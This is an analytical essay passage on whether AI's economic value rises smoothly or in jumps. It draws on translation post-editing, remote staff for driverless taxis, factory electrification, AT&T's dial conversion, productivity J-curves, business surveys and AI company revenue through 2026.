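Translation has the longest record of people correcting AI's output for pay. Early systems made so many mistakes that translators often found it quicker to start from scratch. As the systems improved, agencies began to send translators machine drafts to correct, a practice called post-editing. Some clients also wrote manuals in short sentences with a fixed vocabulary, which machines translate better. Many clients now ask for a light edit of internal documents and a full edit only of texts they will publish.

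The software company Autodesk tested machine translation with human editing on 12 translators. In *A Productivity Test of Statistical Machine Translation Post-Editing in a Typical Localisation Context* (2010), Mirko Plitt and François Masselot found that editing took 43 percent less time than translating from scratch. All 12 worked faster, with speed gains ranging from 20 to 131 percent. Machine translation was far worse then than it is now, and most people would not have trusted it to translate a manual without a human check.

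In 2022 the translation company Translated published an analysis of about two billion edits by professional translators. The average time to correct a machine's draft had fallen from about 3.5 seconds a word in 2015 to about 2 seconds. That is a drop of about 8 percent a year, close to the nearly 10 percent implied by Merali's experiment. The company described the trend as surprisingly steady, which is consistent with a smooth rise in value.

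Editing time cannot fall to zero while a person reads every word. Translated estimated that a top translator needs about one second a word to check a good translation by a colleague. At that speed a person can approve 3,600 words an hour, compared with about 1,000 in 2015. When a client drops the check, only computing capacity limits the amount of text translated, so gradual gains in editing can end in a jump in quantity.

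Machines already translate a great deal of text without human editing. In 2016 Google said that its free service translated more than 100 billion words a day, and people would have paid a translator for almost none of that text. Readers accepted unedited machine translations of web pages and messages when the quality was still poor, while publishers and courts kept paying for human work. Because machines have taken over different kinds of text at different times, any jump in value is spread out over time across the market as a whole.

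Translators have not kept all of the gain. Agencies usually pay less per word for editing than for translating. If an editor needs 57 percent of the time, as at Autodesk, and receives 60 percent of the usual rate, hourly pay hardly changes and the client gets nearly all of the saving. In a 2024 survey by the Society of Authors, a British trade union, 36 percent of translators said they had lost work to generative AI, and 43 percent said it had reduced the value of their income. Members chose whether to respond, and the survey covers a single moment, so the evidence on pay is much weaker than the evidence on editing time. A fall in translators' incomes would also be a poor measure of the total value of translation, because clients and readers gain when prices fall.

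### Ghost work

The best-known account of such arrangements is *Ghost Work* (2019), by the anthropologist Mary Gray and the computer scientist Siddharth Suri. They studied people who do small online tasks that software cannot, usually for low pay and without the customer knowing. In one of their examples, an Uber driver shaves off his beard, and the app can no longer match his selfie to the photograph on file. A worker in India compares the two pictures and decides within moments whether the driver can work that day.

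Gray and Suri argue that such jobs keep appearing as AI improves, because each advance makes it possible to automate something more ambitious, and the new system has gaps that need people. They call this the paradox of automation's last mile. Self-driving cars created the job of remote agent, and usable machine translation created the job of post-editor. Salvador describes a 2026 study by Kaplan, Zoe Szajnfarber and Helveston that found the same pattern in driverless taxi services, where companies split up the driver's tasks, combined some into new jobs and created other jobs to support the automated system.

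This supports the view that people will go on filling gaps for a long time, but it doesn't show how large the gaps will be. A task that once took a driver half an hour may leave a human agent with less than two minutes' work, and both count as human labor behind the machine. If the new tasks keep shrinking relative to output, people can stay involved indefinitely without preventing a steep rise in value.

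Ghost work can also be read less favorably, as hidden help that makes a system look more capable than it is. Markey's report takes this view of driverless cars, arguing that frequent help from remote staff would undermine the companies' claims of autonomy. Cruise, a competitor then owned by General Motors, gave some grounds for this suspicion. In November 2023 the *New York Times* reported that Cruise had about 1.5 operations workers for every car, who intervened every 2.5 to 5 miles. Passengers could not have told such a service from one that rarely needed help.

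Hidden human help can lead forecasters to think that AI has already reached the handover when people are still doing much of the work. Later, when the AI can manage alone, they may see no change in the service and miss a large fall in its cost. Waymo's staffing figures limit how much hidden help its cars could be getting. Seventy agents could not secretly be driving 3,000 cars, and even if they were busy every minute, they could give each ride less than two minutes on average. Tesla has not published a comparable number, so forecasters cannot make the same calculation for its service.

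### Services that left no record

These cases come mainly from companies that survived and chose what to publish. Waymo has reported the number of its remote staff for only one date, so there is no earlier figure to measure the fall against. Klarna announced its success in the first month and the problem with quality more than a year later. Neither company has reported what would have happened without AI, so nobody can separate the effect of AI from the effects of new markets, lower prices or better management.

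Failed services leave even less of a public record. CPUC's *AV Program Quarterly Reporting*, kept by California's public utilities regulator, lists the companies that have filed reports on their self-driving passenger services. Voyage stopped filing after January 2021, Argo AI after August 2022, Ghost after February 2024 and Cruise after August 2024. The list gives no reasons, and leaving it does not always mean failure, since Cruise had bought Voyage. But Argo AI closed when Ford and Volkswagen stopped funding it, and General Motors gave up on Cruise's taxis in December 2024. Waymo is now the only company reporting under the state's full deployment program. It has redacted parts of its public reports as confidential, and regulators are still reviewing those claims.

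The missing companies matter because they may be the ones where gap-filling failed. A company that needs more than one worker for every car loses money on each ride and may close before its software improves enough to need fewer. Its investors would have paid for years of human help and received almost nothing, as the missing-piece argument predicts. A history that includes only Waymo would show a steady fall in human help but leave out any companies that ran out of money before they could reduce theirs.

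## What earlier reorganizations of firms show

Waymo needed years to build a large service after its first driverless rides, although it could design that service from scratch. Most firms have to fit a new technology into work they already do, which can take much longer. Around 1990, many economists could not explain why productivity was growing slowly while computers were spreading quickly. *The Dynamo and the Computer* (David, 1990) compared this with electric motors, which had also spread through factories for decades before productivity rose sharply.

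Slow reorganization can affect the arrival of value in three different ways, which writers often merge. Suppose a technology could eventually raise a country's output by 30 percent:

- **Spreading out:** firms reorganize in different years, so output rises by about 3 percentage points a year for ten years.
- **Delay:** nothing happens for ten years, and then output rises just as it would have done at the start.
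- **Storing up:** firms install the technology for ten years with little benefit, then reorganize at about the same time, so most of the gain arrives in two or three years.

Only spreading out makes the rise smoother. Delay changes the date but not the shape, and storing up makes the rise steeper.

### From one steam engine to a motor on every machine

In most nineteenth-century factories, a single steam engine or water wheel drove all the machines. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes how the engine or wheel turned long metal shafts hung from the ceiling, and how belts carried the motion down to the machines. The machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. Every shaft turned all day, even if only a few machines were in use, and turning the shafts alone took between a third and three quarters of the engine's power. If a shaft broke, a room or even the whole factory stopped.

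Manufacturers probably began driving machinery with electric motors in 1883. At first they put a large motor where the steam engine had been and kept the shafts and belts. In 1895, one such motor drove 1,200 looms at a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut.

In the 1890s some manufacturers divided their machines into groups, each with its own motor and a short shaft. This arrangement, called group drive, let them run one department without turning the shafts in the others. General Electric's plant in Schenectady, New York, was using 43 motors this way by 1892.

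The last step was unit drive, in which each machine had its own motor and the factory needed no shafts. Manufacturers could then arrange machines in the order of the work, so materials needed less handling. Overhead cranes could run where the shafts had been, and workers had better light and more control over each machine's speed. A few firms adopted unit drive before 1900, but Devine concludes that it became the most common form of electric drive only after the First World War.

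The table combines Devine's figures for American manufacturing. The two productivity measures are set at 100 in 1879.

| Year | Electric motors' share of power for machinery | Output per hour worked | Output per unit of capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | under 5% | 146 | 70 |
| 1909 | 25% | 167 | 59 |
| 1919 | 53% | 187 | 49 |
| 1929 | 78% | 322 | 75 |

### Whether the early stages paid for themselves

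Electrification counts as a smooth rise in value only if factories gained something from the early arrangements. They did, but the direct savings were small. Using a large electric motor to turn the old shafts was usually cheaper than steam only in plants that needed little power or could get cheap hydroelectric power from a distance. Group drive typically cut coal use by 20 to 25 percent, but fuel made up only about 0.5 to 3 percent of the cost of a product, so the saving was less than 1 percent of total cost.

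Group drive also let firms put related machines together in specialized shops. A breakdown stopped only one group of machines, and many manufacturers paid less for fire insurance because belts no longer ran through holes in the floors. In 1893 the owners of a textile mill in South Carolina chose General Electric's proposal for group drive even though it was the most expensive offer, so they evidently expected benefits beyond savings on coal.

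Unit drive saved little more power than group drive and usually cost more to install. Each motor had to meet its own machine's maximum demand, so a factory often needed five to seven times as much motor capacity. The benefit was higher output. In 1901 the engineer F. B. Crocker summarized reports from manufacturers whose output had often risen by 20 or 30 percent with the same floor space, machines and workers.

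Devine presents these reports as evidence for unit drive, but Crocker was writing about electric driving in general. Few factories had a motor on every machine in 1901, so some of the gain probably came from group drive. However, the reports came from enthusiasts at engineering meetings, and firms with disappointing results had less reason to speak.

National figures suggest that most factories gained much less at first. David and Wright (2003), in *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*, estimate that total factor productivity (output relative to labor and capital combined) in American manufacturing grew by only 0.2 percent a year from 1909 to 1919, then by 5.3 percent a year from 1919 to 1929. Yet electric motors' share of power rose by similar amounts in the two decades, 28 and 25 percentage points. The early stages were therefore profitable enough for firms to adopt, but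 adoption was a poor guide to how much value firms had gained so far.

### Why productivity surged in the 1920s

According to David and Wright, manufacturing output per hour worked grew by about 1.5 percent a year before the war and by 5.1 percent a year in the 1920s. Manufacturers therefore made as much progress in ten years as they would have made in about 34 years at the old rate. This was a sharp break from the earlier trend, but it was spread over the decade, so it was not a jump of the kind that AI Impacts counts. Growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main industry groups.

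The usual explanation is that gains had been building up in factories that had electric motors but the wrong layout. A firm with a serviceable old building had little reason to replace it just to rearrange the machines. Machine makers also had to redesign their tools to take a motor, and small firms had to wait for a cheap public supply of electricity. The share of electricity for their motors that factories bought rather than generated themselves rose from 36 percent in 1909 to 57 percent in 1919.

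David and Wright suggest that investment in new factories surged in the 1920s because the First World War had delayed it and firms caught up when conditions became favorable. If each firm had waited for its own building to wear out, the change would have been spread over many years.

But electrification probably did not cause the whole surge. Suppose every factory using electric motors in 1929 had gained 30 percent, the upper end of Crocker's usual range, during the decade. If those factories accounted for 78 percent of output, manufacturing productivity would have risen by about 23 percent, but it rose by about 68 percent. According to *The Dynamo & the Computer*, an online summary of David's paper, the growth of electric motor capacity can statistically account for about half of the acceleration.

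David and Wright attribute much of the rest to changes in the labor market. Mass immigration from Europe had ended, and the real hourly wage of industrial workers was 50 to 70 percent higher after 1920 than a decade earlier. Employers hired more selectively and kept their workers longer. Ford's assembly-line methods were also spreading. In a passage quoted in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2023), the economist Richard Langlois gives more credit to America's willingness to let new firms and methods displace old ones than to any particular technology.

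Japan electrified its factories at about the same time, but productivity growth there was much steadier. David and Wright report that it averaged 2.2 percent a year from 1908 to 1920, 4.3 percent in the 1920s and 2.2 percent in the 1930s. Japanese industry was still moving from hand work to machines, so many small firms adopted electric motors without first building a factory around steam. The comparison suggests that a surge is more likely when many old arrangements are in place and there is an interruption such as the war. American factories are good evidence that gains can be delayed and then arrive quickly, but not that every major technology follows the same path.

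### AT&T's telephone operators

A factory owner could keep the old shafts when buying a new motor. AT&T, which ran most of the American telephone network, had less freedom because nearly everything it did depended on its operators. Feigenbaum and Gross (2021), in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, trace how it replaced them with machines that connected calls automatically. Almon Strowger invented the first such machine in 1889, but AT&T did not install its first dial telephones until November 1919, in Norfolk, Virginia, and it converted its last local exchange in June 1978.

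Part of the early delay was technical. AT&T tested automatic equipment in the early 1900s and found it neither saved much money nor improved the service. The machines took roughly another decade to match operators on speed and accuracy. In 1917 AT&T began advising its regional companies to install them in large cities, and its engineers expected to need 70 to 80 percent fewer operators.

By then the company had built its whole business around operators who connected calls by hand. They also timed calls, wrote out billing tickets, looked up numbers and helped callers who had trouble. To do without operators, AT&T had to give customers new telephones, directories and numbers, teach them to dial, change its accounting and ask regulators to approve new prices. It also needed a way for callers to dial the names of exchanges, which they had previously spoken to the operator, so it printed letters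 next to the numbers on the dial.

Feigenbaum and Gross use a model to show why automating one part of such a system may not save money. In the model, several activities all depend on one shared task, such as connecting calls. Automating a task lowers costs, but so does using the same method, people or machines, for both an activity's own task and the shared one. Suppose an activity costs 1 unit before any savings, automating either task saves 0.1, and using the same method for both saves 0.15. If people do both tasks, the activity costs 0.85. If the firm automates only the shared task, the cost rises to 0.90. If it automates both, the cost falls to 0.65.

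In this example the first machine makes the firm worse off, and most of the benefit depends on completing the set. This closely resembles the missing-piece argument, except that the missing pieces are changes to the organization rather than skills the machine lacks.

AT&T used people and temporary arrangements to ease the change. Its engineers developed partly mechanical switchboards that could link old exchanges with new ones, and operators continued to handle long-distance calls, inquiries and emergencies. In cities of up to 100,000 people, the number of operators fell by nearly half after the changeover, much less than the engineers had expected. The number of clerks and mechanics rose.

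#### Why AT&T moved city by city

The more customers a city had, the harder it was to connect calls by hand. A network with Q subscribers has Q(Q − 1)/2 possible connections, so a town with 450 subscribers has about 100,000, and a city with 45,000 subscribers has just over a billion. Operators in big cities had to pass calls between many exchanges, and AT&T feared that it would run out of suitable people to hire.

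Larger cities tended to convert earlier, which fits this explanation. In Feigenbaum and Gross's sample, 98 percent of the 50 cities that were largest in 1910 had at least partly converted by 1940, compared with 79 percent of the next 50, 31 percent of those ranked 101 to 500, and 7 percent of the rest. The share of young women who worked, a rough guide to how hard it was to hire operators, did not predict which cities converted early.

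In most smaller cities, AT&T switched everyone to dialing at once, usually after months of preparation. In large cities, it converted one exchange at a time. Nationally, the share of AT&T's telephones with dial service rose from 32 percent in 1930 to 60 percent in 1940, an average of less than 3 percentage points a year. Feigenbaum and Gross identified 688 cities that had made the change by April 1940. If a city with 0.1 percent of the country's telephones converted overnight, the national share would rise by only 0.1 percentage points.

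The AT&T case is therefore good evidence that the value was both delayed and spread out over time. The share of dial telephones rose without a surge, although that share does not directly measure value. The value probably arrived earlier than the rise in the share, because AT&T started with the cities where it had the most to gain. If it converted each exchange as soon as the savings covered the cost, its net gain would also have risen without a jump at each conversion, as in the models of firms that switch at the break-even point.

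The local change was still abrupt for the operators. In *Answering the Call of Automation*, Feigenbaum and Gross found that existing operators were more likely to be in lower-paid work, or no longer working, ten years later. Young women who entered the labor market afterwards were no less likely to have a job, because employment grew in offices and services.

Geography also made the national rise gradual, because AT&T had to install equipment in every exchange. Operators could keep serving one city while machines took over in the next. An AI company, by contrast, can release a new model to all its customers on the same day.

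AT&T was also a regulated monopoly, which may have affected its pace. Feigenbaum and Gross argue that this does not explain the long delay, because regulators let the company raise prices to cover investment in machines, and because handling calls by hand limited its growth. Automation was also slow under publicly owned telephone services. Britain opened its first automatic exchange in 1912 and closed its last manual one in 1976, and in Australia the change took from 1912 to 1991.

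### Computers and new ways of working

Electrification and the telephone exchanges are single histories, so it is hard to separate the effects of the technology from everything else that was happening. Comparing many firms can help. *Information Technology, Workplace Organization, and the Demand for Skilled Labor* (Bresnahan, Brynjolfsson and Hitt, 2002) used detailed data on individual American firms to study computers, new ways of organizing work, and new products and services. An earlier version of the paper also reported that surveyed managers thought computers gave workers more autonomy and required more skill.

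The researchers tested whether the three changes were complements, meaning that each is worth more when a firm also makes the others. They found evidence of this in firms' purchases and in their productivity. Computers also had a larger effect on the demand for skilled workers in firms that had reorganized.

Such an interaction can make value arrive late. Suppose computers alone raise a firm's output by 2 percent, reorganization alone raises it by 1 percent, and the two together raise it by 8 percent. A firm that buys computers first gains 2 percent immediately and another 6 percent when it reorganizes. Someone who looked only at the first few years would conclude that computers were not very useful.

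But the study does not establish that firms went through these stages. Good management may explain why some firms buy more computers, reorganize more often and are more productive. *Organizational Redesign, Information Technologies and Workplace Productivity*, a later study, notes that productivity was a secondary subject of the 2002 paper. The 2002 results make a delay plausible, but they do not show how long it lasted or whether a surge followed.

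### The productivity J-curve

Reorganization also affects measured productivity, as Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson described in a 2021 paper on the "productivity J-curve". When a firm adopts a major new technology, its staff spend time redesigning procedures, training and preparing data. Official statistics count these hours as an input but usually do not count the improved organization as an output. Measured productivity therefore falls at first and rises later, tracing a J.

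Suppose 100 workers make 100 units of goods a year. For two years, ten of them stop making goods to redesign the work. The firm makes 90 units a year with the same number of employees, so measured productivity falls by 10 percent. The ten then return to production, and all 100 workers make 105 units a year.

When the redesign is finished, measured productivity rises from 90 to 105, or almost 17 percent. But output is only 5 percent higher than before the project began. Most of the measured increase comes from people returning to their usual jobs. The firm gave up 20 units of output during the redesign, so it needs four years of extra output to recover them.

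The statistics understate productivity at first and overstate it later. If the redesign was worth the 20 units it cost, the firm was producing 100 units' worth of goods and improvements throughout the first two years, and its true productivity had not fallen. Afterwards, part of the extra output is a return on that investment. If the return is 10 percent a year, it accounts for 2 of the 5 extra units, and only the other 3 are an improvement in productivity.

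A J-curve in the statistics can therefore make the value of a technology look more delayed and more sudden than it is. In the AI-chain model, the same pattern appears because improvements become more valuable once AI does several steps in a row. Both explanations can be true. *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution*, a later defense of the comparison between computers and electric motors, argues that several explanations of slow productivity growth can hold at once.

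### Early AI in American factories

Data from American manufacturers suggest that the early losses can be real and not just a statistical error. *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that 22.8 percent of plants in a Census Bureau survey of about 28,500 used some form of AI in 2021, mostly for tasks such as inspecting products with cameras, planning maintenance and forecasting sales. The survey predates ChatGPT.

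In *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) combined the answers into an index of how widely each plant used AI. After they adjusted for differences in size, age, industry, equipment, management and other technology, plants one standard deviation higher on the index were 1.33 percent less productive. Without most of these adjustments, plants that used more AI appeared to do better, because they were often larger and already used more advanced technology.

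The researchers also tried to estimate AI's effect on plants close to the borderline between using it and not using it. To do so, they used the fact that plants whose managers did not name a lack of AI expertise as an obstacle used slightly more AI. They assumed that this difference in expertise affected productivity only through AI use. On that assumption, an increase of one standard deviation in AI use lowered productivity by about 44 percent.

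This larger estimate is fragile. The two groups of plants differed in AI use by only about 8 percent. If that means 8 percent of a standard deviation, the estimate comes from scaling up a productivity difference of roughly 5 percent. Managers who noticed a shortage of AI skills might also run their plants better in ways the survey missed, and even a small difference of that kind would change the estimate considerably. McElheran and colleagues warn that the figure does not apply to firms that were well prepared for AI. The evidence for some early loss is much stronger than the evidence for a loss of this size.

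Other changes at the plants look like disruption from reorganization. Plants using more AI held more half-finished goods, which suggests that the steps of production had become less well coordinated. They also bought more industrial robots and employed fewer people. Older plants lost the most, partly because they stopped using methods that had worked, such as tracking production targets. In an April 2025 draft, McElheran and colleagues attributed about a third of the older plants' losses to dropping such methods; by December their estimate was about half.

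The later results were better. Firms that had adopted AI by 2017 generally grew faster over the next four years than firms that had not. Among younger plants, a one-standard-deviation increase in AI use was associated with about 2 percent more growth in output per worker over the period. McElheran and colleagues also found that plants without AI were more productive if other plants in the same firm used it, so figures for the adopting plant alone may miss some of the benefit.

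But the losses and the gains come from different comparisons. The researchers do not know exactly when each plant adopted AI and could not follow a typical plant through the J-curve from losses to gains. The later growth figures also include only businesses that survived. These results support the view that firms suffer real losses before they benefit, but the later improvement among young plants was modest, so they do not show that a surge was building.

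### Cases chosen for how they ended

Historians study factory electrification because it eventually transformed manufacturing. Many other technologies must have spent years in firms without improving productivity and then disappeared, but these rarely come up in discussions of delayed gains. In 1915, an economist with only productivity figures could not have told whether electric motors were about to raise output sharply or had already delivered most of their benefit. Low productivity growth after a firm adopts AI is therefore weak evidence that a surge is coming.

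The choice of cases can also make reorganization seem slower than it usually is. Feigenbaum and Gross call AT&T a cautionary tale and chose it partly because the change took so long. They point out that American farmers quickly adopted hybrid seed corn where it suited local conditions, without much change to how they farmed. Doctors also adopted vaccines and antibiotics quickly in the mid-twentieth century. A technology that fits into existing work can have a large effect soon after it becomes good enough.

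An AI program that spots fraudulent payments may fit into a bank's existing procedures, while an agent that takes over several connected jobs may require the bank to reorganize around it. The first kind of use can produce value early, when the second is still causing losses.

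## Business surveys and revenue figures

Whether the value of AI has risen smoothly since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022 depends on what counts as value. More people use AI at work every quarter, but the share of companies that see any effect on profit has stopped growing. Pay records up to the end of 2024 show no effect on the earnings of people who use AI. Sales at the leading AI companies have grown faster than almost anyone forecast.

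### How many people and businesses use AI

The US Census Bureau regularly asks businesses whether they use AI. Goldman Sachs reported in December 2026 that 25 percent did, up 0.4 percentage points from the previous reading (IBTimes UK, *Goldman Sachs Tracks 208,000 Announced AI Layoffs*, 2026). The share was above 60 percent among computing and publishing firms (UA.News, *Goldman Sachs*, 2026). The Bureau broadened its question in November 2025 to cover AI in any business function, so the change in wording alone could explain a jump in the series around that date.

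The polling company Gallup surveys employees instead. In 2023, 21 percent of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, according to The Independent's *Americans are embracing AI in the workplace at remarkable speed*. By the third quarter of 2026, the share was 53 percent, and 16 percent used it daily, according to Kemp's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026). The figures in between come from Kemp's *AI Use at Work Rises*, TechRadar's *Is this the tipping point for AI at work* (2026) and Semafor's *More US employees are using AI, poll finds* (2026).

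| Quarter | At least a few times a year | Daily |
|---|---|---|
| Q2 2025 | 40% | 8% |
| Q3 2025 | 45% | 10% |
| Q4 2025 | 46% | 12% |
| Q1 2026 | 50% | 13% |
| Q2 2026 | 52% | 15% |
| Q3 2026 | 53% | 16% |

Daily use doubled in 15 months, rising by one or two points every quarter. With about 23,000 people in each survey, a one-point change could be sampling error, but a large jump would be obvious. No large jump occurred in the winter of 2025–26, when coding agents improved sharply.

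The gap between the 25 percent of businesses and the 53 percent of employees using AI is partly due to people who use it without their employer's involvement. For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed Danish workers in occupations well suited to chatbots. Among those whose employer neither encouraged nor provided chatbots, about 40 percent had used one at work.

The number of people who use AI is a poor measure of its value, because someone who asks a chatbot three questions a year counts as a user. Frequent users told Gallup that they spent less time searching and writing, but most reported no change in collaboration or mental effort. In organizations that had adopted AI, only about one employee in ten strongly agreed that it had transformed how work gets done. Gallup's *AI and Workplace Productivity* concludes that the benefits are concentrated in individual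 tasks rather than in wider systems of work. We would expect this pattern if people are filling gaps but few organizations have redesigned their work.

### Effects on profit

The consulting firm McKinsey surveyed 1,719 people in 97 countries in May and June 2026. In *The state of AI in 2026*, Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026) report that 89 percent worked for an organization that regularly used AI in at least one part of the business, but only 37 percent credited AI with any contribution to operating profit. In 2025, 39 percent did, according to Aktagon's *Most Organizations Still Pilot AI While High Performers Scale Through Workflow Redesign* (2025). McKinsey reasonably calls this essentially unchanged, since a two-point fall is too small to distinguish from no change in a survey of this size.

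These are individual respondents' impressions, not audited accounts, and the 37 percent is the share who saw any effect, whatever its size. If AI had added 1 percent to profits at each of their organizations last year and 4 percent this year, the share would be 37 percent in both years. McKinsey separately counts "high performers", who attribute at least 5 percent of operating profit to AI and describe its impact as significant. They remained at about 6 percent of respondents. Few organizations therefore seem to have moved from small gains to large ones, although the survey could have missed substantial growth below 5 percent.

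Eighty percent of respondents said AI had improved their own productivity. Such gains could fail to reach profits for several reasons. Staff may spend the saved time on less valuable work, or the extra output may stall at a later stage, as it did between writing code and releasing software. The company may also still be in the early, costly part of a J-curve. About a fifth of respondents said that AI's operating costs had limited their use of it. Or competitors may adopt the same tools and cut their prices, so that the value goes to customers. Flat profits are therefore weaker evidence against the reply to the missing-piece argument than they first appear.

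### Redesigned workflows and results

Nearly three quarters of McKinsey's high performers said they had fundamentally redesigned workflows because of AI, up from 55 percent a year earlier. Only a quarter of other respondents said they had. AI Native Landscape's *78% Use AI, 80% See No Bottom-Line Impact* summarizes an earlier edition of the survey, which compared 25 characteristics of organizations and found that workflow redesign had the strongest link to an effect on profit.

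Only 92 respondents were high performers, against 1,429 who were not. Ignoring the survey's weighting, about 68 of the high performers and 357 of the others had redesigned their workflows. About 16 percent of those who had redesigned were therefore high performers, compared with roughly 2 percent of those who had not. The difference is large, but about five in six respondents who had redesigned their workflows were not high performers at the time of the survey.

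The difference also doesn't show that redesign raised profits. A well-managed company is more likely to reorganize successfully and to make money from a new tool. High performers also spent more on AI and had more committed senior leaders. Early profits from AI may have given some companies the money and confidence to redesign more of their work. The same person answered both questions, so an executive who had led a redesign had a reason to credit it with results. McKinsey also has an interest in the finding because it advises companies on such changes.

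In *AI Benefits at Work Unevenly Distributed*, Jeffrey Jones (2026) reports that surveyed employees who use AI say it makes them faster and more creative, but they were also more likely to have good jobs already. The same selection problem made factories with more AI look more productive in McElheran and colleagues' unadjusted data.

A convincing test would follow similar companies before and after some of them redesigned their work, ideally with the first to do so chosen at random. Humlum and Vestergaard come closer to this than McKinsey because they can check what workers report against official records.

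### Pay, hours and jobs

In late 2024, Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 Danish workplaces in 11 occupations, including accountants, software developers, teachers and office clerks. They linked the answers to government records of each person's earnings and hours up to December 2024, two years after ChatGPT's launch. They then compared changes in pay and hours for people who adopted chatbots with those for similar people who did not.

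The estimated effects on earnings, hours and hourly wages were all close to zero, and the data ruled out average effects larger than 2 percent. This was true even for people who used a chatbot every day. Where employers encouraged chatbots, provided their own and trained staff to use them, 19 percent of workers said they saved more than an hour a day. But encouraging chatbots made no detectable difference to a workplace's employment or total wages, even when the employer also provided chatbots and training.

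In the latest version of the study, from March 2026, 85 percent of workers who used chatbots said they spent the time saved on other job tasks. About 17 percent of users in workplaces with active AI programs had taken on new tasks, such as checking AI output or writing rules for its use, compared with 8 percent elsewhere. Workers' tasks had therefore begun to change well before any effect on pay or hours.

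Chatbot users were also more likely to have changed occupation, by an amount equal to about 4 percent of a full-time job per user. The earnings of those who moved grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed workers. Even if AI caused all of that difference, it would raise average earnings by about half a percent, too little for the study to detect.

Pay is also an incomplete measure of value. If AI makes an accountant more productive and the firm keeps the gain, the accountant's wage stays the same. The researchers had company accounts only up to 2022, so they could not check whether employers had gained. Their data end before coding agents became widespread, so the study is good evidence about the first two years of chatbots but weak evidence about 2026.

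Surveys of employers also show small effects on jobs. Humlum and Vestergaard cite a 2026 survey by Yotzov and colleagues, in which many firms used generative AI but few perceived much effect on employment or productivity. An OECD survey found that employers using AI were more than three times as likely to have added staff as to have cut them, according to People Matters' *Goldman Sachs links 208,000 job cuts to AI since 2023* (2026). Eleven percent had cut staff in the past year, and only some of those gave AI as a major reason. Growing companies may be more likely to buy AI, so the OECD survey does not show that AI creates jobs.

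AI may already be reducing employment for some groups. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) reports that US employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI fell about 11 percent between November 2022 and June 2026. Humlum and Vestergaard found a decline among young Danish workers too, but firms that had adopted chatbots did not account for it. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* calls the evidence on current effects inconclusive.

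### What customers pay AI companies

Revenue, by contrast, has grown rapidly. Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number* (2026) adds the annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, which is roughly the latest month's sales multiplied by 12. The total was $2.1 billion at the start of 2024, $6.5 billion a year later, $30 billion at the start of 2026 and $105 billion by August. It tripled in 2024, more than quadrupled in 2025, and was growing at a rate of 7.5 times a year in 2026.

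Few forecasters expected this. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored predictions from the previous 18 months. Superforecasters, who have an outstanding record of predicting world events, had expected the two companies to reach a combined $90 billion by the end of 2026, but Todd says they had already reached $100 billion by July. Even *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress, had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

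Todd's total needs a correction because news reports had overstated OpenAI's revenue. The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s annualised revenue US$20 billion less than previously signalled* reports that OpenAI told investors it was approaching $50 billion at the end of September, not the $70 billion reported in the media. Anthropic counts sales made through cloud companies such as Amazon, while OpenAI does not. Investors had tried to adjust OpenAI's revenue to match Anthropic's method, and arrived at $40 billion for August. When OpenAI later told them that revenue had grown by 70 percent, they applied that growth to the $40 billion, according to Business Today's *OpenAI revenue correction exposes $20 billion estimate gap* (2026).

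If OpenAI's sales instead reached $50 billion after growing 70 percent, they started from about $29 billion. Adding Anthropic's $65 billion at the end of July gives roughly $94 billion for the summer, a little less than Todd's figure but still above the forecast for the end of the year. If Anthropic's sales did not fall, the total would have been around $115 billion by the end of September. A stricter count of Anthropic's sales would have to remove more than a third of them to bring that total below $90 billion. Todd's conclusion about the superforecasters therefore still holds after the correction, but his own median forecast of $225 billion by the end of 2026 now looks too high.

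Forecasters underestimated what AI could do and how much customers would pay for it, but most of them, including Todd, correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now.

These results are compatible because AI revenue is still small. Anthropic estimates in its prospectus that knowledge workers accounted for more than $40 trillion of economic value in 2025, according to The Tribune's *Anthropics IPO filing reveals 1,300% revenue growth, USD 132.9 billion accumulated deficit* (2026). Annual sales of $115 billion are about 0.3 percent of that. If AI were worth three times what customers paid, the benefit would still be less than 1 percent of the value of knowledge work, and most companies would hardly notice it in their profits.

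Revenue is better evidence of value than a survey answer because customers have to pay for the product. But they pay for what they expect to gain, and some of the spending goes on experiments that will fail. Revenue can also understate value, since a price cut lowers the bill for the same work. Anthropic reported net revenue retention of about 900 percent in September 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026), meaning existing customers were spending about nine times as much as a year earlier. This suggests that many of them were satisfied, since people rarely increase their spending that much on something they have found useless. They may still be overestimating its benefits.

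### Whether revenue rises in steps

Anthropic's quarterly results show whether sales jumped when a better model came out. The table uses figures from the company's prospectus, as reported by ABC Color's *Anthropic actualiza su folleto de salida a bolsa* (2026), Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* (2026) and The Tribune. Some quarterly figures are differences between the published totals.

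| Quarter | Revenue (billions) | Growth from previous quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Q1 2025 | $0.38 | |
| Q2 2025 | $0.79 | 109% |
| Q3 2025 | $1.38 | 76% |
| Q4 2025 | $2.05 | 48% |
| Q1 2026 | $4.73 | 131% |
| Q2 2026 | $11.56 | 144% |
| Q3 2026 | $16.96 | 47% |

Revenue growth was slowing throughout 2025, then sped up sharply after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November. Commits among Claude Code users also rose after that release. Revenue grew 5.7-fold in two quarters, then growth fell back to its late-2025 rate. This looks like a single jump, although it took about six months.

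The surge in revenue was a small step by AI Impacts' measure. Growing 5.7 times would have taken about nine months at the average growth rate of 2025, or about 13 months at the slower rate of late 2025, so the surge brought revenue forward by only three to seven months. Sales were already growing so fast that even a 5.7-fold rise in half a year was not far from the trend.

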